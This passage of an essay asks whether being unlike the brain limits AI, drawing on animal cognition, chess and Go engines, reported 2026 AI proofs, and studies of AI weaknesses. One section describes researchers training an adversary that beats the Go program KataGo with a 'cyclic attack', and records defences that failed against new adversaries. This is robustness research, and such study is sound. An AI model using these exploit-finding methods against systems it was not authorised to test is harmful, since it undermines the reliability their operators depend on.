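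- A flexible kind of activity in working memory. When a monkey or a crow holds something in mind, groups of neurons fire in short bursts instead of continuously. Fast bursts accompany the arrival of new information, and slower ones hold the fast ones back.

If these features are necessary, they would supply the premise that the argument from unlikeness lacks, and a critic could then ask whether a machine has them. The case that they are necessary is weak so far, and Güntürkün and colleagues call their list speculative.

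The first difficulty is that birds and mammals are only two lineages, and they began with many of the same parts. They may share a feature because nothing else would work, or because it was the easiest thing to build from the pallium, cells and genes they already had. Engineers can try designs that no animal could reach by small steps from a lizard-like ancestor.

These features also don't distinguish clever animals from less clever ones. Pigeons have a dopamine-rich NCL too, and crocodiles have a tiny one. But pigeons need more examples than corvids to learn an abstract rule, and they have trouble applying what they have learned to new kinds of pictures. Only the number of associative neurons clearly differs between crows and other birds. The features that pigeons share with corvids could still be necessary for corvids' abilities, but they can't be sufficient.

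How demanding the list is also depends on how loosely its items are described, as Bechtel and Mundale said of hunger. No computer has "dopamine fibres in the pallium", but some AI systems fit the looser description "a signal that reports success and changes later behaviour", since developers train them with such signals. Güntürkün and colleagues themselves compare associative neurons to the hidden layers of a deep neural network, the layers between input and output.

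Cephalopods could help settle which brain features matter for intelligence. They have no pallium, so a feature they share with crows and apes is a better candidate for a general requirement than one found only in crows and apes. Bradley Colquitt, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, told Quanta Magazine that working out how octopuses became intelligent might reveal constraints that hold for all animals. Researchers know much less about the octopus brain than about bird brains, and Tosches calls the world outside the vertebrates "a wild west".

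### What all these animals have in common

These experiments refute the claim anatomists made about birds, that planning, flexible learning and a large working memory need a neocortex. But every animal tested thinks with living neurons, has a body, needs food, learns by acting and lives among things that can hurt it, so the experiments cannot show whether a system without any of these could reach the same abilities.

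The evidence from animals also stops well short of human abilities. Crows and octopuses show that very different brains can reach some of the abilities of apes. A critic could accept this and still say that language, science and mathematics need something that only the human brain has. Only one lineage has developed these abilities, so comparing species cannot show which of our unusual traits made them possible.

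The same comparison gives little support to the idea that an animal's abilities depend mainly on how closely its brain resembles ours. Chimpanzee brains have a six-layered neocortex and a prefrontal cortex, and are far more like ours than like a raven's. Yet the chimpanzees scored close to the ravens on the test battery, and neither species has come near the range of things that people can do.

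## Which tasks thought to need human-like thought have machines done in another way?

Every animal that has matched an ape at some task did so with a living brain, which machines don't have. Since the 1950s, people have predicted of one task after another that a machine could do it only by thinking as people do. The argument that AI is limited because it is unlike the brain is missing a premise, that abilities require a human kind of mechanism. Each prediction makes that claim about one ability, and a single machine that does the task by another method refutes it.

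### Chess by search

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought this far too optimistic. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he argued that a strong player first senses which part of the board matters and only then works through particular moves. He said programs could only work through moves, and the number of possible continuations grows too fast for that to get very far. In 1967 an MIT program called Mac Hack beat Dreyfus, though he was not a strong player and had not claimed that no program would ever win a game.

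In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. To choose a move, it looked at each move it could make, each reply, each answer to that reply and so on, and scored the position at the end of each line. It then worked backwards, assuming that each side would pick its best move.

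Suppose move A allows two replies, which lead to scores of +1 and +3 for the program. The opponent will choose the first, so A is worth +1. The program then turns to move B and finds that one reply leads to −2. It can skip B's other replies, because B is worth at most −2. This shortcut is called alpha-beta pruning. With 35 possible moves at each turn, there are about 1.8 billion lines of six half-moves. If the program tries the best moves first, it needs to score only 85,749 of them.

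Deep Blue had 480 special-purpose chips and examined between 100 million and 200 million positions a second. IBM estimated that Kasparov examined about three a second. Deep Blue usually looked about twelve half-moves ahead, and further when one side had few choices.

Engineers wrote Deep Blue's scoring formula with advice from grandmasters, and it covered about 8,000 features of a position. Deep Blue therefore contained human chess knowledge but did not use it as people do. In 1973 William Chase and Simon showed players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master could replace most of the pieces if the position came from a real game, but did hardly better than a beginner if the pieces were placed at random. Masters seem to recognise familiar patterns and then consider a few moves, much as Dreyfus had described.

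Hofstadter had already changed his mind in 1996, when Deep Blue won a game in an earlier match that it lost to Kasparov. He told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought but now realised it did not. He said Kasparov was still a deep thinker, but "you can bypass deep thinking in playing chess".

Hofstadter was wrong about what chess requires. Dreyfus was largely right about how people play, but wrong to expect that a method like Deep Blue's would not get far. Neither mistake is a reason to think Deep Blue's method leads to general intelligence. Kasparov later wrote that Deep Blue was intelligent the way a programmable alarm clock is. Dreyfus held that chess is a special case because its rules fix which facts are relevant, whereas in daily life much of the difficulty is working out which facts matter.

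### Go and chess by self-play

Go then became the standard example of a game that needs human intuition. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a Go enthusiast, told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. He had good reasons to think so. A Go player has about 250 possible moves, compared with about 35 in chess, so looking ahead two moves by each player means considering about 3.9 billion sequences instead of 1.5 million. It is also much harder to write a formula that scores a Go position, because all the stones are alike and their value depends on the whole board.

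DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one in March 2016. In the second game, commentators at first took its Move 37 for a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated that a human player would choose that move about once in 10,000 times.

AlphaGo had started by learning to predict moves from human games. Its successor AlphaZero, which DeepMind described in *Science* in 2018, started from nothing but the rules and taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. It combines a neural network with a search. The network looks at a position and returns two things: a probability for each move, which works as a first guess at what is worth considering, and an estimate of who will win. The search uses these to decide which lines to explore. At each step it picks the move with the highest value of

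Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average result of the lines explored through that move so far, P is the network's probability for it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of times the search has visited the position, and c is a constant.

Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times and c is 1. It has tried move A 79 times, with an average result of 0.10 and a network probability of 0.5. That gives A a score of 0.10 + 0.5 × 10/80, or about 0.16. It has tried move B only 9 times, with an average of 0.05 and a probability of 0.2, which gives B a score of 0.05 + 0.2 × 10/10 = 0.25. The search therefore explores B next, although A has the higher average result so far. If further tries of B go badly, its score falls and the search goes back to A.

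AlphaZero learned by playing itself. Before each move it ran 800 simulations of how the game might continue, then usually played a move it had tried often. After each game the training program adjusted AlphaZero's neural network so that its first guesses about which moves to play were closer to the search's choices, and its estimates of who would win were closer to the actual result. The improved network then guided later searches. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, using thousands of specialised chips.

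AlphaZero then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. Stockfish examined about 60 million positions a second and AlphaZero about 60,000. AlphaZero does far more computing for each position, so the difference in total computing was smaller than those figures suggest. But AlphaZero was much better at choosing which positions to examine, which is the part of chess that Dreyfus thought programs could not do.

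AlphaZero is closer to a human player than Deep Blue was, but still far from one. It examined 60,000 positions a second and played millions of games, which no grandmaster does. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that the network still developed many concepts that human players use, such as king safety. But its openings developed differently from human ones. Early in training it tried a wide range of first moves and gradually narrowed them down, whereas the earliest recorded human games mostly open with the same move, and players added alternatives over the centuries.

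AlphaZero learned chess differently from people, but some of what it learned was new to them and could be taught. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to extract concepts from AlphaZero's network that do not appear in human play. The researchers gave four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, showed them AlphaZero's choices and then tested them on further positions, where they improved. The study is small, and some of the gain may come from practice. The researchers also kept only concepts that another program could learn, so AlphaZero may have others that cannot be taught.

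AlphaZero therefore refutes the claim that playing Go well requires human experience or intuition. It does not show that self-play produces reliable skill in every position, since researchers have found strange tactics that beat superhuman Go programs but would not fool a good amateur. AlphaZero also had fully specified rules, a clear winner and an exact simulation of the game that it could run at will, which few tasks offer.

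### What sceptics said about new mathematics

Mathematics has rules, as games do, but nobody can list all the possible moves. Many sceptics accepted that AI could solve set problems but doubted that it could find anything new. In 2024 François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests of abstract reasoning, described language models as an enormous memory that blends stored patterns and cannot handle real novelty. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued in March 2025 that developers were creating AI that could fill gaps between known facts, like an obedient student, but would not question those facts as an Einstein would.

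That October, an embarrassing mistake seemed to confirm this. An OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Erdős, but Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists them, explained that the model had found solutions other people had already published.

Others pointed to the length of proofs. Nature reported at one point that AI systems could write three or four pages at most. Thang Luong of Google thought that ten pages might come soon but said that a hundred was not yet possible. Even in April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* judged that no single new result was a "world-beating breakthrough". In June, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that the best model had scored 6 out of 10 on previously unseen problems, short of what top mathematicians can do.

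Most of these were fair descriptions of the systems of the time, but they held up for only a few months as claims about what such systems could ever do.

### The results of 2026

According to Quanta Magazine, the first historically significant proof by an AI model came in May 2026, on the unit distance problem. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős's best arrangement was a kind of grid, which mathematicians describe with numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. He conjectured that nobody could do much better. OpenAI's model did better by replacing those numbers with richer number systems from algebraic number theory, a distant field. Mathematicians improved on its result within weeks.

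On 8 September OpenAI announced that a newer model had settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on the same family of equations, called the result a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment".

On 6 October OpenAI released more than 370 further mathematical results. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI estimates that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

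One such task is proving the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns puzzles in which you colour the points of a network, and a rule on each link pairs every colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. If a colouring can satisfy every rule, it is easy to find, because the colour of one point determines the colours of its neighbours. Khot conjectured that when a few rules have to fail, it is extremely hard even to tell a puzzle in which almost all the rules can hold from one in which almost none can.

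A fast method from the 1990s splits a network's points into two groups so that the number of links between them is always at least 87.8% of the maximum possible. If the unique games conjecture is true, no fast method can guarantee a higher percentage unless P = NP, which almost no expert believes.

The Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. In its simplest form, it is about how many prime numbers there are below a given number. If each number x were prime with probability 1/ln(x), we would expect about 78,627 primes below one million. The actual count is 78,498, which is 129 fewer. The hypothesis is that this difference never grows much faster than the square root of the given number, which for one million is 1,000.

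Riemann stated it in terms of the points where a certain function equals zero, and claimed that all the relevant ones lie on a single line. In August Anthropic reported that Claude had raised the proportion of these points known to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. By October an AI had proved that none is more than 3/8 away from the line; before that, mathematicians had been unable to rule out any distance below 1/2. Then Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof that he had found with Claude.

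The proof is a file of about 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written checkers had accepted it. Aaronson (2026) points out in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that, by then, no AI result with a Lean certificate had been retracted, though several without one had.

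Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI proved Valiant's conjecture about a quantity called the permanent. For a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Determinants of large tables are easy to compute. Valiant conjectured in the 1970s that no reasonably small formula-like circuit can compute large permanents, and Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) notes that researchers had long seen a proof of this as a warm-up for proving that P and NP differ. Anthropic's proof establishes a larger minimum size for the circuit than OpenAI's.

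### How alien are the proofs?

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for years. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes messages Moshkovitz sent on the night the AI's proof was released, comparing the paper to something written by a person on psychedelics. Proofs in this area encode the answer to a puzzle with a lot of repetition, so that a checker can catch an error by reading only a few symbols. A well-known example, the long code, records the reply to every possible yes-or-no question about the answer, which means 16 questions for an answer with four possible values. The AI's proof uses a new, recursive code instead of the long code or its usual replacement. Moshkovitz called the new code "some alien craziness" and suspects that a more natural proof may exist.

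Most researchers expected that multiplying two large n-by-n matrices would turn out to take roughly n² steps. OpenAI's model found a method that takes about n<sup>9/4</sup> steps, using an approach completely different from earlier ones, and in November it proved that no method can do better. Aaronson recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that colleagues had often told him they were extremely confident the exponent was 2. A system that only repeated the opinions in its training text would have given 2 as well.

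Yet much of this work builds on human ideas. Tao (2026) explains that Alpöge and Buckmaster's AI-assisted result on fluid equations extends an approach developed by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, which constructs a solution by repeatedly adding small, rapid ripples, each of which the slower flow amplifies until the ripple takes over. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) writes that Alpöge and Buckmaster's later Navier–Stokes proof follows one of the routes that specialists expected. He adds that the Riemann proof appears to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a vast web of conjectures linking number theory to other fields. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks the proof draws on most of the number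 theory of the past fifty years.

An unfamiliar proof can also be simpler than human attempts. Physics World describes a language model that solved an Erdős problem people had worked on for 60 years. They had followed Erdős in treating it as a question about probability. The model set it up differently, and its proof took less than a page. Jared Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, compared the result to the perfect proofs that Erdős liked to imagine God writing in a book.

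No one can yet explain why the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis works. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that, according to Alpöge, a written version ran to about 60,000 pages.

Some critics think this means AI has not really solved these problems. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, from which people learn why something is true. The two used to go together because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without understanding its main ideas. They think a solution needs both, and that OpenAI has so far supplied an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem but not a solution.

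This is a fair account of what mathematicians want, but the systems can still settle questions that people could not. The same systems have been much weaker at explaining a proof well, though that gap may not last. Buckmaster called the first machine-written proof in the fluid project the most horrendous he had ever read, but within weeks he and Alpöge had reworked it into something other mathematicians could follow. Moshkovitz used an OpenAI model to pull the key claims out of the Unique Games paper. So far, people have been able to learn the content of these proofs despite their strange origins, as grandmasters learned from AlphaZero.

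We also know less about how machines' methods differ from ours in mathematics than in chess. Engineers wrote Deep Blue's procedure, so they know it was not a person's. Nobody can fully explain how a language model finds a proof, and these models write out steps in words and symbols, as people do. Their reasoning may be closer to ours than their hardware suggests. If so, the argument from unlikeness loses its premise that AI works by a different mechanism. If their reasoning is very different, they have proved the Riemann hypothesis without reasoning like ours.

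### Does success at narrow tasks add up?

These examples do not show that a method unlike human thought can reach general intelligence. Boston Review describes a syllogism that has circulated among mathematicians: people said that AI could never solve Go, AlphaZero did, and so mathematics will be next. The conclusion does not follow. Failed predictions about chess and Go show that people are bad at judging which tasks need human-like thought, but they could still be right about the next one. The list of examples also includes only tasks that machines have done, so it leaves out those where sceptics have been right so far.

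However, the systems on the list have become much less narrow. Deep Blue played only chess. AlphaZero used one learning method for three games, though it trained a separate network for each. The 2026 results cover most areas of mathematics and came from language models, which also write software, summarise documents and hold conversations. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company began training the model behind its autumn results only on 28 August.

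The three cases still share a clear test of success, since a game has a winner and Lean either accepts or rejects a proof. A system can therefore try many things, keep the ones that work and train on the outcome. This approach may do worse where success is hard to define. De Toffoli and Duede list several parts of mathematics that lack such a test, including developing new concepts, asking new questions and connecting separate fields. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) argues that mathematicians should decide for themselves what happens to their subject instead of waiting to see. But this proposal is about who should choose the questions, and a system might be able to choose good ones even if people don't let it.

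Critics who say that the next task will be different should name it in advance. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Aaronson complains of a "neverending shell game" in which sceptics set a test, watch a machine pass it, and then say that nobody doubted it would. Hofstadter did better. In 1979 he made a prediction clear enough to be proved wrong, and he admitted it when that happened.

### Did the machines borrow their ability from us?

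Another objection is that these results, though real, owe much to human thought. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so a model that proves a theorem has already absorbed centuries of mathematics. The people involved also contributed directly. Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine, whose article Torres summarises, contrasts OpenAI's single prompts with the Riemann proof, on which Alpöge spent months guiding Claude. Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026) reports Alpöge's account that he set the direction and Claude proposed the key chain of steps.

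The objection is right that these results do not show what a language model could do without a human record to learn from. But the argument from unlikeness is about mechanism, and people learn from the same record. No mathematician who grew up without teachers or books would have proved the Riemann hypothesis. If a system with a different mechanism can learn what people have written and then prove what none of them could, the difference did not stop it. A critic could still claim that such systems can never get far beyond the human record. The results so far are evidence against this, though a few months of them cannot settle how far the systems will go.

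AlphaZero is the clearer case because it saw no human games. Results from its predecessors suggest that human examples don't always help. AlphaGo Zero, an intermediate version that learned Go from the rules alone, won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

Self-play is the cleaner case but also the narrower one, because it needs a world that a computer can simulate exactly. Mathematics falls in between. A proof checker can judge an attempt without human help, and Google DeepMind used one called Lean to train AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. But people supplied most of the problems it practised on, as about a million questions that a language model translated into Lean. No system has yet learned advanced mathematics from the axioms alone, the way AlphaZero learned chess from the rules.

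## Which weaknesses of AI come from its unlikeness to us, and do they last?

An AI system could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still fail wherever its way of working differs from a person's. Such failures support the view that unlikeness to the brain limits AI only if they last. AI systems have made many strange mistakes, some of them after their average performance had passed that of the best humans. It is harder to say whether these mistakes limit what AI can ultimately do, because a weakness may only make a system's performance uneven, and much of the evidence comes from systems that newer ones have replaced.

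### Image classifiers take shortcuts

Training rewards a network for right answers, whatever clue it uses to get them. If most photographs of cows in the training set show grass, the network may rely on the grass and fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Researchers call this shortcut learning. A shortcut works on the training examples and on tests that resemble them, but fails when circumstances change.

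The best-known example is image classifiers' reliance on texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos and colleagues tested convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the time, on pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. People mostly classified the pictures by shape, and the networks mostly by texture. Networks trained on pictures with altered textures relied more on shape and classified distorted images more accurately.

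*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that changing how networks were trained affected their texture bias more than making their design more like a brain. Networks designed to match the human visual system had about the same texture bias as ordinary ones, and so did networks that used attention instead of convolution.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, then found faults in the 2018 test. The textures still contained colours and pieces of outline. They covered the background as well as the object, so the networks got more information about texture than about shape. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

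Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. They showed 800 pictures in 16 categories to 20 people and a range of networks. They smoothed away the texture, took out the colour, or cut the picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A coarse grid destroys the overall outline, and a finer one also destroys the shapes of the parts.

An older network called ResNet50 kept 80% of its normal accuracy without texture, so it depended little on texture. It kept only 28% when the researchers shuffled the finer grid, while people kept 76%. Its weakness was a heavy reliance on small details of shape. The same network design kept 62% on the same test when engineers trained it by modern methods, so training alone closed 34 of the 48 percentage points between the network and people. The researchers had picked mostly pictures that a ResNet50 already recognised with confidence,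 so these figures measure how much accuracy each viewer loses when a clue is removed, not who sees better overall.

AI models still take shortcuts. Linsley and colleagues found that the most accurate networks had begun to use backgrounds, labels and watermarks. Language models can take shortcuts too. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a 2025 study of medical questions in which models stayed accurate when the researchers left out key information, but became unstable after minor changes to the questions. A model that answers correctly without the information it should need must be using some other clue.

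Shortcuts make a system less reliable outside familiar conditions. They would be a permanent limit only if no training could remove them, and the ResNet50 result suggests that training can remove many of them.

### Superhuman Go programs lose to a simple trick

KataGo is a Go program that learned mainly by playing itself, as AlphaZero did, and plays far better than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a second program, the adversary, trained to beat it. The adversary wins by exploiting KataGo's mistakes, not by playing Go well. In its most reliable tactic, the cyclic attack, it lets KataGo form a ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring, which KataGo treats as safe until it is too late to save.

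The adversary could still beat KataGo when KataGo looked further ahead, making up to 10 million visits to possible positions before each move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the tactic and used it without a computer's help to beat several superhuman programs convincingly.

KataGo's developers responded by adding the attack to its training, but the researchers found ways around this. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested three defences more systematically:

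- They trained the program on positions that people had constructed to illustrate the attack.
- They repeatedly trained new adversaries and then trained the program against them.
- They replaced the program's network with one of a different design.

Some defences stopped known attacks, but none held against a newly trained adversary. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring. Tseng and colleagues find this worrying because it should be easy to build a robust system for Go. The programs are extremely good on average, the game is narrow, and every opponent is trying to win.

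The weakness probably comes from training. A decent amateur knows that in Go, a group of stones is in danger when the opponent has nearly surrounded it, whatever its shape. KataGo seems to have learned an approximation that works for the usual shapes. A program that practises against itself rarely meets an opponent who builds such rings on purpose, so the error goes uncorrected. Tseng and colleagues likewise identify a lack of diversity in training as one of the main gaps. The network with a different design also lost, so the flaw is not limited to one kind of network.

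Despite the flaw, KataGo is still superhuman against anyone who plays normally, but it is less reliable against an opponent who knows how to exploit it. High average skill would not be enough in a field such as computer security, where attackers look for the cases a system handles worst.

The contest was also unusual because the adversary could practise for as long as the researchers liked against a version of KataGo that never changed. No human champion faces an opponent with that advantage, and a champion who lost one game to the ring would watch for it in the next. Part of KataGo's weakness is therefore that it does not learn after training, so it makes the same mistake every time.

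### Language models do worse on rare versions of a task

Texture bias and the ring attack surprised people and were explained later, but researchers predicted language models' errors from their training. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a system trained to predict the next word of Internet text should do better when the correct answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. It should also do better on versions of a task that are common online.

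In one test, McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Well" becomes "Jryy". A shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common on the Internet as a shift of 12, but a person with a pencil would find them equally easy. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence that began "Well, it was not exactly planned" with a shift of 13. Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

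GPT-4's other results fit the prediction too:

- It decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one.
- It reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 53% when it was not.
- It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is how one converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and got 622.4. Asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

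This is strong evidence that how a model learned can affect tasks that seem unrelated to predicting text. McCoy and colleagues compare the errors to human ailments that come from our evolutionary past. Walking upright gives many of us back pain because our ancestors' bodies evolved for walking on four legs. But people still walk well, so a trace of an earlier purpose can last a very long time without preventing a new one.

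These results are from 2023, before developers began training models to reason step by step. The same team tested an early model of that kind, OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). The earlier models had done much worse on rare versions of tasks than on common ones, but o1 did about equally well on both. For example, it formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%.

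The effect had shrunk but not disappeared. In the cipher task, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. When the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that start with "i", o1 was better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It also wrote far more hidden reasoning to form unusual acronyms than usual ones, so rare tasks could take more work even when they no longer caused more errors.

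Several other changes reduce the effect:

- **Tools:** A few lines of computer code can decode any shift equally well. McCoy and colleagues suggested letting models run Python for this reason.
- **Instructions:** *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method for generating better instructions, which helped several models from 2024 and 2025 most on the rarer shifts. The instructions may have helped by explaining how to go round from Z to A. Anyone who had concluded from the original failures that the models could not decode ciphers would have made the mistake that Millière and Rathkopf call auxiliary oversight.
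- **Size:** *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) reports an experiment that added an artificial task to the training text at controlled frequencies. Larger models learned the task when it was rare, and smaller ones did not. A task may therefore be too rare for one model to learn and common enough for its successor.

By mid-2026 this weakness was showing up mainly in longer problems that contradict what a model has learned. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) describes a test that changes the facts in a database but keeps the questions the same, so the right answer according to the table is false in the real world. When a question only required reading one cell, GPT-5.4 Mini did as well with the false facts as with the true ones. When questions required combining tables or several steps of reasoning, models did much worse with the false facts. Stronger models had a smaller gap, but still had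 one. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on open-ended questions about how things would have gone if something had been different. All were far from perfect, though they did better on scientific and technical questions. Newer models had replaced both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 by the end of the year.

People are also influenced by what is familiar. Most of us can say the alphabet forwards much faster than backwards. We are also more likely to accept a bad argument if we believe its conclusion, such as "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers." *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) reports the same kind of bias in language models. The sensitivity to probability that McCoy and colleagues found in these models is much stronger than most people's on simple tasks such as ciphers,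 but people partly share it.

### Confident verdicts on thin evidence

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus think that the difference between how machines and people reach answers can be dangerous even when a machine's answers look right. Their main evidence is a study by Loru, Quattrociocchi and others, published in the journal PNAS in October 2025, that compared how people and language models judge news sources.

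People and models often gave the same final ratings but used different criteria, and the models were more confident where evidence was thin, as with some politically controversial sources. People who held back explained that the evidence was uncertain or uncorroborated, or that a mistake could have serious consequences. The models tended to stay confident even when the researchers had explicitly told them that the evidence was uncertain. Loru and colleagues call this pattern "epistemia", meaning that a plausible-sounding judgement has replaced one that weighs the evidence.

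Quattrociocchi and colleagues treat this as a warning about new situations. They point out that older definitions of general intelligence, such as Legg and Hutter's from 2007, require a system to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones. There is usually little evidence in a new situation, so good judgment requires noticing when one does not know enough.

Suppose a model and an experienced editor agree on 90 out of 100 news sources. That isn't enough to conclude that the model can replace the editor. If most of the 90 are well known, we can learn little from their agreement about how the model will handle an unknown source. If the other ten are the sources with the least evidence, the model's confidence will exceed the editor's most where a mistake is most likely, and we wouldn't see this in a high average score.

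This is a good reason to compare models' confidence with their accuracy, but it is weaker evidence of a lasting limit. A judge who declines to answer may miss things that a bolder one gets right, and people are often overconfident too. The models' confidence may also come from how companies train them, since the people who rate their answers may prefer ones that sound sure. If so, different ratings could change it. The study covered models from 2025 or earlier, so it does not show how well the models of late 2026 recognise the limits of their evidence.

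### Learning an unfamiliar game

Critics have long said that AI systems need enormous numbers of examples, while people can learn from a few. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a solver learns from a few examples. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids and has its own rule, which turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

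Progress on the second version was slow, then very fast. In the 2025 competition, which requires programs to run offline on limited hardware, the winner solved 24% of the hidden puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition with 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026. It consists of simple games with no instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and how the game works, and plan. People can solve all of the games, but in the spring GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, traced these scores to three systematic kinds of error in 160 recorded games, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In July, GPT-5.6 scored only 7.8%, which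 The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called scandalous for a model that could do so much else.

It did not last. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from September, and Faisal gives those from December:

| Model | Standard set-up | With the company's own memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
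| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not in Faisal's report |

The two set-ups differ in what a model can remember. In the standard one, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The companies' versions also preserve its earlier reasoning between moves and condense long histories so that they still fit in its context window. In July, OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6's score by turning on two such settings. The model then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

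Both the surrounding software and better models contributed to the 99.9%, although Constantin (2026) credits the software alone in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The software supplied memory, not hints about the games, and a person who forgot most of their earlier thoughts while playing would also do badly. The standard scores also rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in early September, so the models themselves had improved greatly. A good part of the original failure came from the test conditions, and the next generation of models overcame the rest.

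The tests also measure how efficiently a player learns. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize says that it turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of the game and plan its moves. This is not obviously different from how people learn games.

A high score on ARC-AGI-3 does not establish general intelligence. A system can pass a test by a method that works only for that test, and the score alone doesn't show whether it did (Roitblat, 2025, *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*). Companies and competitors knew what sort of games to expect and could train for them. Roitblat also wrote that current models could not solve problems that need a new insight unless someone had already published the answer, but the unit distance result has since made that claim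 out of date. The ARC Prize Foundation is preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, and it will test whether systems can invent new ideas.

### How much data it takes to get there

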